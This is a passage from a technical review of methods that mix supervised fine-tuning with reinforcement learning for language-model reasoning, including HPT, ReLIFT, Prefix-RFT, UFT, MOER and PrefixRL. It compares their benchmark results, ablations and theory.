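Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and compared HPT with their own runs of the other methods. The general average covers ARC-Challenge and GPQA-Diamond.

| Method | Six mathematics benchmarks | Two general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 44.5 | 46.4 |
| RL alone | 43.1 | 58.8 |
| SFT, then RL | 46.5 | 49.3 |
| LUFFY | 49.8 | 60.1 |
| HPT | 52.7 | 62.3 |

More than a third of HPT's 2.9-point lead over LUFFY comes from the 30 problems of AIME 2024, where HPT scores 33.0 and LUFFY 26.1. The two are level on AIME 2025. HPT's 6.2-point lead over SFT followed by reinforcement learning is less trustworthy, because the paper doesn't give the settings for that baseline's SFT stage. Limozin and colleagues couldn't verify the baseline, and their own corrected version of the two-stage method scored higher than HPT.

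On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, HPT averages 41.9, compared with 36.9 for SFT, 34.7 for LUFFY and 34.0 for reinforcement learning alone. On Llama-3.1-8B, HPT averages 18.2 and LUFFY averages 13.2, but the baseline scores for this model come from the LUFFY paper, so the training conditions may differ.

A problem-by-problem count on MATH-500 seems to show that HPT learns to solve new problems without losing the ability to solve old ones. The HPT model solved 58 problems that the reinforcement learning model missed, and missed 15 that the reinforcement learning model solved. Against LUFFY the counts are 43 and 16, a net lead of 27 problems. But the benchmark scores of 89.2 for HPT and 88.4 for LUFFY differ by only four problems, so the counts probably come from a different evaluation run from the scores, and some of the differences must be due to chance.

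As expected, imitation dominates the early steps of HPT training, then declines to a small but nonzero share. This decline takes longer for the weaker 1.5B model. Responses grow longer early on and remain long once reinforcement learning takes over. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment with light SFT, by contrast, reinforcement learning removed most of the added length. HPT may preserve the added length because it continues to use imitation on failed problems.

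### How much to imitate, and how strongly

Two sets of ablations on the 1.5B model test the switch itself:

| Threshold | Loss on the demonstration | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | SFT | 41.9 |
| 1/8 | SFT | 38.7 |
| 2/8 | SFT | 39.0 |
| 0 | LUFFY's off-policy reinforcement learning loss | 38.1 |
| 0 | LUFFY's loss plus 0.1 times SFT | 40.3 |

Raising the threshold extends imitation to problems that the model sometimes solves, and the score falls by about three points. Lv and colleagues' description of this test conflicts with their formula. They write that a threshold of 1/8 keeps the model on reinforcement learning if it gets at least one rollout right. That would be the same rule as a threshold of 0, and the 3.2-point gap between the two runs would be noise. Under the formula, the model needs two correct rollouts to stay on reinforcement learning at 1/8 and three at 2/8. They probably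 used the formula, since the share of imitation rose with the threshold.

Adding a little SFT to LUFFY's weaker loss recovers more than half of the 3.8 points that separate it from plain SFT. So on this model, imitating strongly on fewer problems worked better. Lv and colleagues did not publish a threshold test for Llama, the only model for which they chose a threshold of 2/8.

### ReLIFT: saving up the failures

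Ma, Liang and colleagues (2025) introduced ReLIFT in *Learning What Reinforcement Learning Can't*, published three months before HPT. ReLIFT imitates in separate steps. It grew out of an experiment in which they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by SFT and by reinforcement learning on the same 8,000 problems, then tested both models on 1,000 others. Reinforcement learning did better on problems the original model had solved in at least three of eight attempts. SFT did better on problems the original model had never solved, but it also made the model fail some it used to get right.

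ReLIFT runs GRPO as usual and, whenever a problem has no correct rollout, adds its demonstration to a buffer. When the buffer holds 64 demonstrations, the trainer makes one SFT update on them and returns to GRPO. Each GRPO step covers 128 problems, so if half of them have no correct rollout, an SFT update follows every GRPO step. If only 5% have none, an SFT update follows about every ten GRPO steps. The SFT loss includes a small entropy bonus to keep imitation from narrowing the model's outputs.

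Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks and MMLU-Pro, ReLIFT scores 52.6, LUFFY 50.9, and SFT followed by reinforcement learning 50.8. The SFT-then-RL run used 8,640 demonstrations, the same number as ReLIFT. HPT's average of 52.7 covers a different set of benchmarks, so it is not directly comparable to ReLIFT's 52.6. On the five mathematics benchmarks that both papers report, HPT averages 54.1 and ReLIFT 52.3.

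The timing of the SFT steps mattered a great deal. When an SFT step followed every GRPO step, on the same problems, the model's score collapsed to 23.8. SFT steps at fixed intervals, with the same number of demonstrations as ReLIFT, gave 49.1. A third variant, which filled the buffer with problems the model could already solve, scored 45.5. That would be good evidence for choosing problems the model fails to solve, but the variant's five mathematics scores are identical to those that a later paper on a related method, MIFO, lists for plain reinforcement learning, so one of the two papers probably contains a copying error.

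Ma and colleagues also varied the threshold and the buffer size together, in shorter runs scored on mathematics only:

| Imitate if the success rate is at most | Buffer of 64 | Buffer of 128 | Buffer of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.0 | 47.8 | 45.9 |
| 1/8 | 40.4 | 49.3 | 47.1 |
| 1/4 | 40.3 | 46.7 | 49.1 |

A higher threshold does badly with a small buffer, but a larger buffer fully makes up for it by grouping the same demonstrations into fewer updates. This suggests that a high threshold does harm by making the model imitate too often, and that demonstrations for half-solved problems aren't harmful in themselves. HPT has no buffer, so raising its threshold always increases the share of imitation in each batch.

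### SuperRL and SASR

The rule that HPT uses for Qwen had already appeared in *SuperRL* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025). SuperRL applies a reinforcement learning loss if any rollout earns a reward and the SFT loss if none does. Its experiments cover a wider range of data than the shared test bed. Liu and colleagues trained separately on five mathematics datasets and tested each model on seven benchmarks. SuperRL beat reinforcement learning alone in 24 of the 35 combinations and, by the published scores, SFT followed by reinforcement learning in 30.

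Half of its ten losses to reinforcement learning came from training on LIMO, a set of 817 hand-picked hard problems. It did even worse on HiTab, a separate set of questions about tables, where it scored 18.5%, compared with 30.0% for reinforcement learning alone and 38.6% for the staged recipe. Liu and colleagues suggest that one lucky success ends imitation too early, before the model has learned how to read tables. Elsewhere in the paper they blame frequent imitation for tying the model too closely to the demonstrations. The first explanation implies that the model needed more imitation and the second that it needed less, and no experiment tests which is right.

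They also tried replacing the switch with a blend of both losses, whose weights the model learns during training. The blend did worse than the switch in almost every combination. After training on problems from OpenR1, it scored 10.4% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, while SuperRL scored 73.7%.

SASR, which Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Step-wise Adaptive Integration of Supervised Fine-tuning and Reinforcement Learning*, ignores the success rate. After an SFT warm-up, each whole step is either SFT or GRPO, chosen at random. The probability of SFT is

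$$p = \frac{G_{\text{last}}}{G_{\text{last}} + \gamma\, G_{\text{warm-up}}}$$

where $G_{\text{last}}$ is the size of the gradient at the latest SFT step, $G_{\text{warm-up}}$ its size at the end of the warm-up, and $\gamma$ a constant (unrelated to HPT's threshold). With $\gamma = 1$, $p$ is 0.5 when the two are equal and 0.2 when the latest gradient is a quarter as large. The idea is that a large SFT gradient means the model has moved far from the demonstrations and needs pulling back.

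The measure is rough, because a gradient gives the steepness of the loss, which need not grow with distance. SASR also measures the gradient only at SFT steps, so if the model drifts during a run of GRPO steps, $p$ stays the same until the next SFT step. A model that solves every problem in its own way would still be pulled towards the demonstrations.

On models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, SASR averaged 48.4% over two mathematics datasets and a set of logic puzzles. Two epochs of SFT followed by one of GRPO gave 43.5%, strict alternation between the two losses gave 45.2%, and a fixed schedule that gradually reduced SFT gave 46.3%. Less than half of SASR's lead over the staged recipe therefore depends on reacting to the gradient. Strict alternation worked here, although it ruined the model in the ReLIFT experiment. The warm-up may have helped, and so may the demonstrations, which for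 one of the datasets came from a small Qwen model instead of DeepSeek-R1.

### MIFO: protecting what reinforcement learning has learned

Every SFT step in these methods could undo part of the reinforcement learning before it. In *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that SFT changes a model's parameters much more than reinforcement learning does, in every layer. Much of that change is unnecessary. When they cancelled a random half of each model's parameter changes, the SFT model's score fell only from 29.3 to 28.4, while the reinforcement learning model's fell from 35.5 to 29.9.

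Their method, MIFO, starts from ReLIFT's alternation and limits the SFT phases in two ways. It computes the SFT loss only on the demonstration tokens where the model's entropy is highest. And it freezes the parts of the model that reinforcement learning has changed most. After each reinforcement learning phase, the trainer measures how far each block of parameters has moved and combines this with a running score from earlier phases:

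$$\tilde{C}_i = \alpha\, C_{i-1} + (1-\alpha)\, \Delta\theta_{\text{RL},i}$$

The trainer freezes the blocks with the highest scores during the next SFT phase and unfreezes them before reinforcement learning resumes. Because the score measures total movement, blocks with many parameters tend to score higher.

On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks and MMLU-Pro, the two restrictions help about equally when used alone:

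| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Alternation only (ReLIFT) | 34.0 |
| With freezing | 38.4 |
| With high-entropy tokens only | 39.2 |
| With both (MIFO) | 40.0 |

Adding freezing to the token filter gains only 0.8 points, so a trainer could get most of the benefit from the filter alone, which is simpler. The starting score may also be too low, since the ReLIFT paper reports 36.5 for the same model and benchmarks. On the 7B model, MIFO scored 54.3, higher than ReLIFT's 50.6 but about the same as SRFT's 54.1.

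### Weak points of a hard switch

Eight rollouts give a poor estimate of how well the model can solve a problem. The table shows how often HPT would choose imitation for problems with different true success rates:

| True success rate | Threshold 0 | Threshold 2/8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 100% |
| 10% | 43% | 96% |
| 20% | 17% | 80% |
| 50% | 0.4% | 14% |

Averaged over many problems, the hard switch therefore behaves like a smooth one, and imitation fades gradually as the model improves. But for any single problem, the choice between imitation and reinforcement learning is partly luck, and there is little chance to correct it later. For example, ReLIFT's main run visits each problem less than twice on average.

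A rollout that reaches the right answer by a wrong argument does more harm than one that fails by bad luck. The verifier still gives it a reward of 1, so HPT with a threshold of 0 skips the demonstration and reinforces the wrong argument with an advantage of +0.875.

*Hindsight-Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) bases its switch on a Bayesian estimate of the success rate, $(1+S)/(2+N)$ for $S$ successes in $N$ rollouts. With eight rollouts, this gives 0.1 for no successes and 0.2 for one. The estimate can take only nine values, so setting a cutoff is equivalent to choosing how many successes still count as failure, as in HPT. The paper recommends a higher number when the verifier is unreliable or one success is weak evidence. A higher number also means more imitation, which lowered the score for HPT on Qwen.

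The other weak point is how strongly the methods imitate. HPT and ReLIFT apply the unweighted SFT loss to demonstrations for problems the model always fails, and these are likely to be far from anything it would write. According to *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026), the most damaging tokens are those where the model is confident of a different continuation. They produce very large gradients, which can overwrite general abilities, and leaving them out nearly eliminated forgetting on the paper's benchmarks. However, a model may fail a problem because it is confident of a wrong step, in which case those tokens contain the correction.

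With a lower learning rate, each imitation step changes the model less. ReLIFT's SFT steps use one-fiftieth of the rate of its standalone SFT baseline. For SFT in general, *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found that a low rate reduces forgetting but never matches the target-task performance of a higher rate, even with more epochs. The choice of teacher also affects forgetting. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), SFT on solutions by a Qwen model caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in another Qwen model.

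HPT's published scores show no sign of such damage. On the 7B model, its average across two general benchmarks is 3.5 points higher than that of reinforcement learning alone, although two benchmarks are limited evidence.

A trainer could also add a second condition to the switch and skip demonstrations that are too improbable under the model. *Rollout-Time Intervention* (2026) tested this on a navigation task, where the training text was a corrected version of the model's own failed attempt. It discarded corrections whose perplexity under the model was too high. An intermediate limit worked best. With no limit, the success rate rose steadily but levelled off clearly lower. A strict limit did well at first but then fell behind because it discarded too many useful corrections.

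## Starting from part of a demonstration and training on it: Prefix-RFT

HPT and ReLIFT train on a whole demonstration or on none of it. Prefix-RFT, proposed by Huang and colleagues, gives the model the opening of a demonstration (the prefix) and has it write the rest. The update covers both parts, so the model imitates the prefix and learns from the result of its own ending.

### One prefix in a group of eight

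1. The model writes seven rollouts from the problem alone.
2. The trainer cuts off the demonstration partway through, and the model continues from the cut.
3. The trainer scores all eight solutions as one group, as in LUFFY.
4. Every token of the eighth solution gets that solution's advantage, including the tokens in the prefix.

The eighth solution takes the place of an ordinary rollout, so the method generates no more text than GRPO with groups of eight. If $k$ of the seven ordinary rollouts are correct, the prefix gets an advantage of $(7-k)/8$ when the continuation succeeds and $-k/8$ when it fails:

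| Correct ordinary rollouts | Prefix advantage if the continuation succeeds | Prefix advantage if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.875 | 0 |
| 3 | +0.5 | −0.375 |
| 6 | +0.125 | −0.75 |

The middle column is the same as in LUFFY. The last column has no counterpart there, because LUFFY's complete demonstrations are always correct. Suppose three ordinary rollouts succeed, and the model makes an arithmetic mistake after a correct prefix. The prefix then gets −0.375, so training makes it less likely because of the later mistake. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026), which also restarts rollouts from saved prefixes, leaves the prefix out of the loss to avoid this kind of misplaced credit.

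On average, though, the advantage has the right sign. If ordinary rollouts succeed with probability $p$ and continuations with probability $q$, the expected advantage of the prefix is $\tfrac{7}{8}(q-p)$. Training therefore tends to reinforce a prefix that raises the success rate, and tends to suppress a correct prefix only if it commits the model to a method the model can't finish. But for any single problem, the result still depends partly on luck, as it does with HPT's switch.

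On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the success rate of continuations from a prefix approached 100% within the first 100 steps and stayed above the overall success rate throughout training. The gap narrowed as the model improved, so imitation faded, as it does in LUFFY. In a run on the 1.5B model, the loss on demonstrations fell most for the problems the model solved least often.

### Training only on uncertain tokens

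For prefix tokens, Prefix-RFT divides by the probability under the recent copy of the model, just as GRPO does for rollouts. The importance ratio therefore starts at 1. With an advantage of 0.875, a prefix token with probability 0.01 gets a push of 0.87 on its raw score, compared with about 0.07 in LUFFY. Clipping still limits the total change within a batch. (For agents, *From Trajectories to Prefixes* (2026) makes a different choice and takes the denominator from an SFT checkpoint.)

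Updates this strong can outweigh the learning signal from the rollouts. In the first 25 steps, the average gradient norm was 0.44 when Huang and colleagues trained on every prefix token and 0.23 when they trained on none. To prevent this, they rank the prefix tokens in each mini-batch by the entropy of the model's prediction, keep the 20% with the highest entropy, and set the advantage of the rest to zero.

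| Prefix tokens | Average entropy | Model's first choice matches the demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest 20% | 0.0035 | 99.9% |
| Middle 60% | 0.63 | 79.7% |
| Highest 20% | 3.19 | 29.8% |

The entropy filter can treat two tokens differently even when the model gives them the same probability. Suppose the model gives the demonstration's next token a probability of 0.01. If the model spreads its probability evenly over 100 tokens, the entropy is 4.6, and the filter probably keeps the token. If it gives 0.99 to one other token, the entropy is 0.06, and the filter probably drops the demonstration's token. CHORD's weight $p(1-p)$ would be 0.0099 in both cases. Prefix-RFT can therefore teach a rare token strongly where the model is uncertain, but it can rarely correct a step where the model is confident and wrong.

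Huang and colleagues compared five filters in runs of 300 steps:

- The highest 20% gave the best training reward and a benchmark average of about 50. It also gave the shortest solutions, at 2,000 to 2,500 tokens.
- The highest 50% and the highest 80% did worse. With 80%, the model quickly picked up the length of the demonstrations instead of getting better at the problems.
- A random 20% only delayed this drift towards the demonstrations' length.
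- The lowest 20% did worst, and lowered both the reward and the benchmark scores.

Part of their explanation is that training on a smaller share of tokens should leave more room for the reward signal. But they also measured that the highest 20% of tokens carry 77.7% of the prefix's gradient. A random 20% should carry only about a fifth of it, and still did worse, so which tokens the filter keeps seems to matter more than how much gradient it removes. The result for the lowest 20% is harder to explain, because the model already predicts almost all of those tokens. Their gradient is close to zero, so training on them should be nearly the same as not training on the prefix at all.

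The filter made a large difference in full-length runs. Prefix-RFT averaged 51.8 with the filter and 45.7 when it trained on every prefix token. With no training on the prefix, it averaged 45.4, about the same as ordinary reinforcement learning.

### Shortening the prefix

At each step, the trainer draws the prefix length, as a fraction of the demonstration, uniformly between a lower limit and 0.95. The lower limit follows a cosine curve from 0.95 down to 0.05 over the 500 steps:

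$$\ell_{\text{low}}(t) = 0.05 + 0.45\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi t}{500}\right)$$

The first prefixes contain 95% of the demonstration, so training starts close to imitation. The average prefix length falls to about 73% of the demonstration halfway through training and 50% at the end. From the start of training, the model also practises without a prefix in the other seven rollouts.

The schedule also evens out how often each part of a demonstration appears in the prefixes. Late steps, such as drawing the conclusion, appear only in long prefixes. With the cosine schedule, about 30% of prefixes reach the point nine-tenths of the way through the demonstration, compared with only 6% if lengths were drawn uniformly between 0.05 and 0.95 throughout training.

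Huang and colleagues tested the uniform alternative on the 7B and 1.5B models. It scored lower than the cosine schedule on both, but higher than SFT alone or reinforcement learning alone. With this alternative, the gap between the reward with a prefix and the overall reward started small and widened, so the prefix got little reinforcement early on, when the model had the most to learn from it.

### Results on mathematics and code

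On the shared test bed with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Prefix-RFT had the highest averages in the paper:

| Method | Six mathematics benchmarks | Three general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 44.1 | 47.5 |
| RL alone | 45.5 | 57.3 |
| SFT, then RL | 48.2 | 44.8 |
| LUFFY | 50.1 | 57.8 |
| Prefix-RFT | 51.8 | 58.4 |

Prefix-RFT beats reinforcement learning alone by 6.3 points on mathematics and 1.1 on the general benchmarks. Huang and colleagues evaluated Prefix-RFT and the published LUFFY model five times each and got averages of 51.5 and 49.2. Sampling at test time therefore doesn't explain the gap, but differences between training runs still could. The SFT baselines come from the LUFFY paper, and the corrected SFT of Limozin and colleagues scores 52.2 without reinforcement learning.

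Prefix-RFT also outscored reinforcement learning alone on two smaller models, 41.1 to 30.0 on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 32.8 to 30.3 on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. It kept most of its lead with far fewer or weaker demonstrations, and it outperformed the other methods when the model had up to 2,048 attempts at each AIME problem.

A smaller experiment applied the same recipe to programming. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on coding problems with demonstrations by GPT-5.4, and measured the percentage of problems solved on three tests:

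| Method | MBPP+ | HumanEval+ | Coder1 test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 35.9 | 37.8 | 10.8 |
| SFT | 6.3 | 4.4 | 0.7 |
| SFT, then RL | 50.0 | 44.7 | 31.6 |
| RL alone | 61.3 | 64.9 | 40.4 |
| Prefix-RFT | 64.0 | 68.9 | 42.9 |

SFT cut the model's score on writing working programs from 36% to 6%. Reinforcement learning afterwards raised the scores above the base model's, but they stayed well below those of reinforcement learning alone. The paper doesn't explain the drop. The SFT run may have gone wrong, or the demonstrations may have suited such a small model badly, so comparing Prefix-RFT with SFT followed by reinforcement learning is hardly fair here. The comparison with reinforcement learning alone is more useful. Prefix-RFT scored 2.5 to 4 points higher, using demonstrations that harmed the model when it imitated them in full.

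### UFT: a small fixed weight on the prefix

Unified fine-tuning (UFT), which Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2025), in *UFT*, proposed shortly before Prefix-RFT, also starts rollouts from part of a solution. It trains on the prefix with an ordinary SFT loss, whose weight doesn't depend on the reward:

$$J_{\text{UFT}} = J_{\text{RL}}(\text{continuation}) + \beta \sum_{t<L} \log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t}), \qquad \beta = 0.001$$

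Here $L$ is the position of the cut, and $J_{\text{RL}}$ includes the usual penalty on drift. UFT needs a separate loss for the prefix because all four rollouts on a problem share it. Their advantages sum to zero, so the rewards alone would give the prefix almost no net gradient. In Prefix-RFT, seven of the eight solutions start without a prefix, so the prefix can be evaluated by comparing the eighth solution's reward with theirs.

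UFT draws its prefix from at most five sentences. The expected share of these sentences included in the prefix falls from 95% to 5% over the first 300 steps. The last 200 steps use no prefix, so the model finishes training under the same conditions as in the test.

UFT's inventors trained small models on arithmetic puzzles, school and competition mathematics, and logic puzzles, using the solutions supplied with the datasets. These are averages over nine benchmarks:

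| Model | RL alone | SFT, then RL | UFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 3.3 | 7.3 | 9.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 16.1 | 11.7 | 22.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.2 | 17.3 | 30.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.8 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0 | 4.8 | 3.7 |

UFT's gains are largest on the two smallest Qwen models, which seldom find a correct answer on their own. On the 3B models, UFT comes second to reinforcement learning in one case and to the staged recipe in the other. On the shared test bed, Huang and colleagues measured 44.2 for UFT, slightly below reinforcement learning alone. They also tried the fixed weight of 0.001 in Prefix-RFT. Their table lists that run's average as 43.8, but its six scores average 45.5, so the fixed weight neither helped nor hurt.

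The paper's theoretical claim is that prefixes make exploration exponentially cheaper. It models a solution as a path through a tree, with $B$ choices at each of $H$ steps and a reward only at the end. If one leaf is correct and nothing distinguishes it in advance, any reinforcement learning method must try at least $B^H/4$ leaves to reach a 50% success rate on the hardest such problem. With prefixes, the number needed grows only as

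$$O\!\left(\frac{B H^5 (\log B)^2}{\Delta^2}\right)$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in reward between a correct and an incorrect answer. A prefix that stops one step before the end leaves only $B$ choices to try. Once the model has learned the last step, a slightly shorter prefix makes the step before it learnable, and so on back to the start.

With 10 choices per step and 20 steps, the lower bound without prefixes is $2.5 \times 10^{19}$ leaves. UFT's full guarantee is about $7 \times 10^{12}$ if the model starts with no preference among the choices and $\Delta$ is 0.9, as in the experiments. At 12 steps or fewer, the constants make UFT's guarantee larger than the lower bound.

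The theorem covers a simplified algorithm that has separate parameters for each point in the tree and tries every possible next step along its path. A language model shares its parameters across problems and starts out giving some steps much higher probability than others, so neither bound predicts how much training it needs. The comparison also leaves out SFT, even though a single demonstration in this tree contains the entire correct path, which a model could learn by imitation without exploring. The result is a good argument for using demonstrations, but it gives no reason to prefer prefixes to SFT followed by reinforcement learning.

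### MOER: falling back on the full demonstration

*MOER* (Zhong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) aims to keep training from making a correct prefix less likely when the continuation fails. The model continues from a prefix, and if its continuation is wrong, the trainer replaces it with the complete demonstration, a step the paper calls selective rollback. The guided solution is therefore always correct, and its advantage is never negative.

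For the first 50 steps, the prefix contains all of the demonstration's reasoning, and the model writes only the final answer. The prefix then shrinks to 10% along a cosine curve. If the model can't finish from the prefix, it gets the full demonstration, as in LUFFY. This rollback needs no extra generation, but the model has already generated the discarded continuation. LUFFY avoids that generation by using stored text.

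MOER takes its loss for the guided solution from TRAPO, a method that Su, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Trust-Region Adaptive Policy Optimization*, introduced. TRAPO gives a prefix only when the model's earlier attempts at the problem score poorly, and it limits the SFT weight on improbable tokens. MOER multiplies that weight by the advantage and a constant:

$$w = 0.2\, A^* \min\!\left(1, \frac{p}{0.1}\right)$$

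Tokens with a probability $p$ above 0.1 all get the same weight, and below 0.1 the weight is proportional to $p$. Before it is multiplied by the advantage, the weight of the token with probability 0.01 is 0.02, a quarter of its weight in LUFFY. TRAPO's tests show why some limit is necessary. Over five mathematics benchmarks, its guided rollouts averaged 52.7 with no loss on the prefix, 32.3 with a plain SFT loss and 56.6 with the limited SFT loss.

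MOER applies this loss to the continuation as well. The model writes the continuation itself, but it starts from a point it would seldom reach alone, and rollback keeps only the successful ones. Zhong and colleagues found that the model gives these tokens clearly lower probabilities than the tokens of its ordinary rollouts, so they treat the continuation as off-policy.

They re-ran the competing hybrids on Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

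| Method | Six mathematics benchmarks | Three general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix-RFT | 44.3 | 55.9 |
| CHORD | 45.2 | 57.4 |
| LUFFY | 48.4 | 57.3 |
| ReLIFT | 48.6 | 57.3 |
| MOER | 49.1 | 59.0 |

TRAPO collapsed in the same comparison, averaging 2.0 on mathematics. Prefix-RFT scored 7.5 points below its published result and also below the 45.5 of reinforcement learning alone. Zhong and colleagues attribute the drop to failed continuations, which they say reduce the method to plain GRPO. But their score for Prefix-RFT is close to what Huang and colleagues got without the entropy filter, so a difference in how the re-run applied the filter could also explain the drop. Either way, the published lead of Prefix-RFT is not easy to reproduce.

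MOER's own lead on mathematics is half a point. The ablations suggest that little of it comes from prefixes:

| Version | Mathematics average |
|---|---|
| LUFFY | 48.4 |
| Full demonstrations with MOER's losses | 48.6 |
| Shrinking prefixes without rollback | 46.2 |
| Shrinking prefixes with rollback, continuation treated as on-policy | 48.9 |
| MOER | 49.1 |

Without rollback, the success rate of the guided solutions fell to zero and entropy rose sharply. Rollback adds 2.9 points to a method that uses prefixes, but a method that trained on whole demonstrations would not need it and would lose only half a point.

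The advantage was larger on code. Starting from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MOER solved 38.3% of the problems in LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming tasks, and LUFFY solved 33.8%. MOER's answers were also about a third as long.

### Choosing the prefix length from the results

Prefix-RFT and MOER shorten prefixes on a fixed schedule. *Balancing Reference Guidance and Free Generation in Trajectory Rollouts for Reasoning RL* (Wang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) presents Adaptive Reference Guidance (ARG), which instead learns how much of the demonstration to reveal. ARG uses prefixes only on problems where all eight rollouts fail, and it falls back on the full demonstration if no continuation succeeds.

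Wang and colleagues take the model's own correct solutions as the ideal training text and ask which prefix brings the accepted solution closest to them. Let $d$ be the probability that the model finishes correctly in a different way from the demonstration, and $S$ the negative log-probability of the part of the demonstration that remains hidden. They prove that the distance, measured by KL divergence, is

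$$\log\frac{P}{\pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)} - d\,S + (1-d)\log(1-d)$$

where $P$ is the model's success rate without a prefix. The first term doesn't depend on the prefix and the last lies between −0.37 and 0, so the best prefix is close to the one that maximises $dS$. A longer prefix tends to raise $d$, but it lowers $S$, because it leaves the model less unfamiliar text to replace with its own.

The prefix with the highest success rate is therefore not always the best. Late in a run on Qwen3-8B, prefixes that ended with a quarter of the demonstration's total surprise remaining led to a correct continuation 44% of the time. Prefixes that ended with half remaining succeeded only 24% of the time but scored higher on $dS$, and ARG came to select them more often.

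ARG solved the most of 150 competition problems, with 12 attempts at each. On Qwen3-4B it solved 101, compared with 100 for the next-best method and 96 for GRPO. On Qwen3-8B it solved 105, compared with 101 for the next-best method and 94 for GRPO. The 4B model solved 85 when the complete demonstration was put into every failed group, with no attempt at a continuation.

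## Starting from part of a demonstration without training on it: PrefixRL and POPE

Prefix-RFT, UFT and MOER train the model on both the prefix and the continuation. In PrefixRL and POPE, the model continues from the prefix, but every prefix token has a weight of 0 in the update.

The idea is older than its use on language models. *Reuse your FLOPs*, which introduced PrefixRL, lists forerunners going back to 2003. In one, Salimans and Chen (2018) trained a program to play Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with very rare rewards, using one recorded game. They started the program near the end of the recording and moved the starting point earlier as the program improved, which researchers call a reverse curriculum. Chang and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to language models in *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF*, where a model learning from human preferences starts some responses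 partway through stored ones.

### How PrefixRL works

PrefixRL is for problems that the model almost never solves. The main experiments use Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after SFT on long reasoning solutions. Researchers at Meta picked 1,000 competition problems that this model had failed in all of 512 attempts, then kept sampling until it had solved each problem once. These solutions are the demonstrations, so the method doesn't need a stronger model or a person to write them.

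1. The trainer cuts each solution at three random points between 40% and 80% of its length. Each prefix, placed after the problem, makes a new "prefixed problem". The training set contains 3,000 of these and the 1,000 originals.
2. The model writes eight rollouts for each problem. On a prefixed problem, all eight continue from the same prefix.
3. The trainer subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and updates the model on the text it wrote itself.

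Suppose the model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts from scratch and 40% of the time from a prefix. A group of eight attempts then contains both successes and failures 0.8% of the time without the prefix and 98% of the time with it. In practice, accuracy often stays near zero as the prefix gets longer, then jumps once the prefix includes the key idea.

Masking the prefix removes very little here because, as in UFT, all the rollouts in a group share the prefix, so their updates to it would cancel out. Masking has a real effect in Prefix-RFT, where only one solution in the group has a prefix.

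### What the theory guarantees

Training on altered problems could pull the model away from solving the original ones. However, the paper's consistency theorem shows that any model that maximises the total reward on prefixed and original problems also maximises the reward on the originals. The theorem assumes that every stored solution is correct and that some model of the kind being trained can write exactly those solutions with probability 1.

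The theorem follows from the maximum reward of 1 per problem, which limits the total over 4,000 problems to 4,000. A model that reproduces every stored solution reaches 4,000, so any other best model must reach it too, which requires solving all 1,000 originals every time. The theorem doesn't cover a model that falls short of this optimum, and such a model may have to do worse on one group of problems to do better on the other.

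A second theorem bounds how far training falls short after $T$ updates with $N$ rollouts each. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J^* - J(\bar\pi_T) \le C\left(\sqrt{\frac{D}{T}} + \sqrt{\frac{\log(TM/\delta)}{N}}\right)$$

Here $J$ is the expected reward on the original problems, $J^*$ is the highest value any model of this kind can reach, and $\bar\pi_T$ is a mixture of the models from all $T$ updates. $D$ is the KL divergence between $\mu$, the model that produced the stored solutions, and $\pi_0$, the starting model. $C$ is a constant, and $M$ is the number of candidate functions for estimating future reward. The theorem covers a variant that learns such a function, while the experiments use a simpler algorithm without one.

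The first term depends on how far the demonstrations are from the starting model. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, finding a correct solution takes about $R = 1/p$ attempts. Keeping only the correct solutions divides the probability of each one by $p$, so $\mu(y) = \pi_0(y)/p$, and

$$\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi_0) = \mathbb E_{y\sim\mu}\left[\log\frac{\pi_0(y)/p}{\pi_0(y)}\right] = \log\frac1p \approx \log R$$

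The divergence is about 6.9 for a problem that takes 1,000 attempts and 13.8 for one that takes a million. Doubling the number of updates would therefore keep the first term the same for a problem that takes a thousand times as many attempts.

However, the calculation takes $\mu$ to be the starting model restricted to its correct solutions, whereas the theorem's proof takes it to be a model that writes the one stored solution with certainty. The second model's divergence, summed over tokens, is the negative log-probability of that whole solution, or about 2,200 for 10,000 tokens with a typical probability of 0.8. The logarithm in the calculation is a good reason to expect a model's own solutions to suit it, but the theorem as proved doesn't give that logarithm.

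The paper also constructs a worst case in which plain reinforcement learning needs exponentially many attempts but PrefixRL doesn't. Like UFT's theorem, this comparison doesn't include SFT.

### Back-generalization

The theory doesn't cover a model that trains only on prefixed problems, but such a model also improves on the original problems. The researchers call this back-generalization. They trained a model only on problems with prefixes in a certain range of lengths, then tested it with prefixes of every length and with no prefix. Accuracy rose first at lengths near the trained range, then at shorter lengths, and eventually without a prefix. When the model trained only on very long prefixes, the improvement took much longer to spread to shorter ones, but 800 steps still produced a measurable gain on the original problems.

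Copying the prefix doesn't explain this. In an experiment on one problem, over half the prefixed versions mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem, and at first the model used it in close to 90% of its continuations. That share fell steadily during training, while an approach using a theorem of Dirichlet became more common, from a start below 2%. The same shifts appeared in the model's answers to the original problem, which it never trained on. The researchers detected strategies by keyword search, and for only two problems, so this evidence is more illustrative than quantitative.

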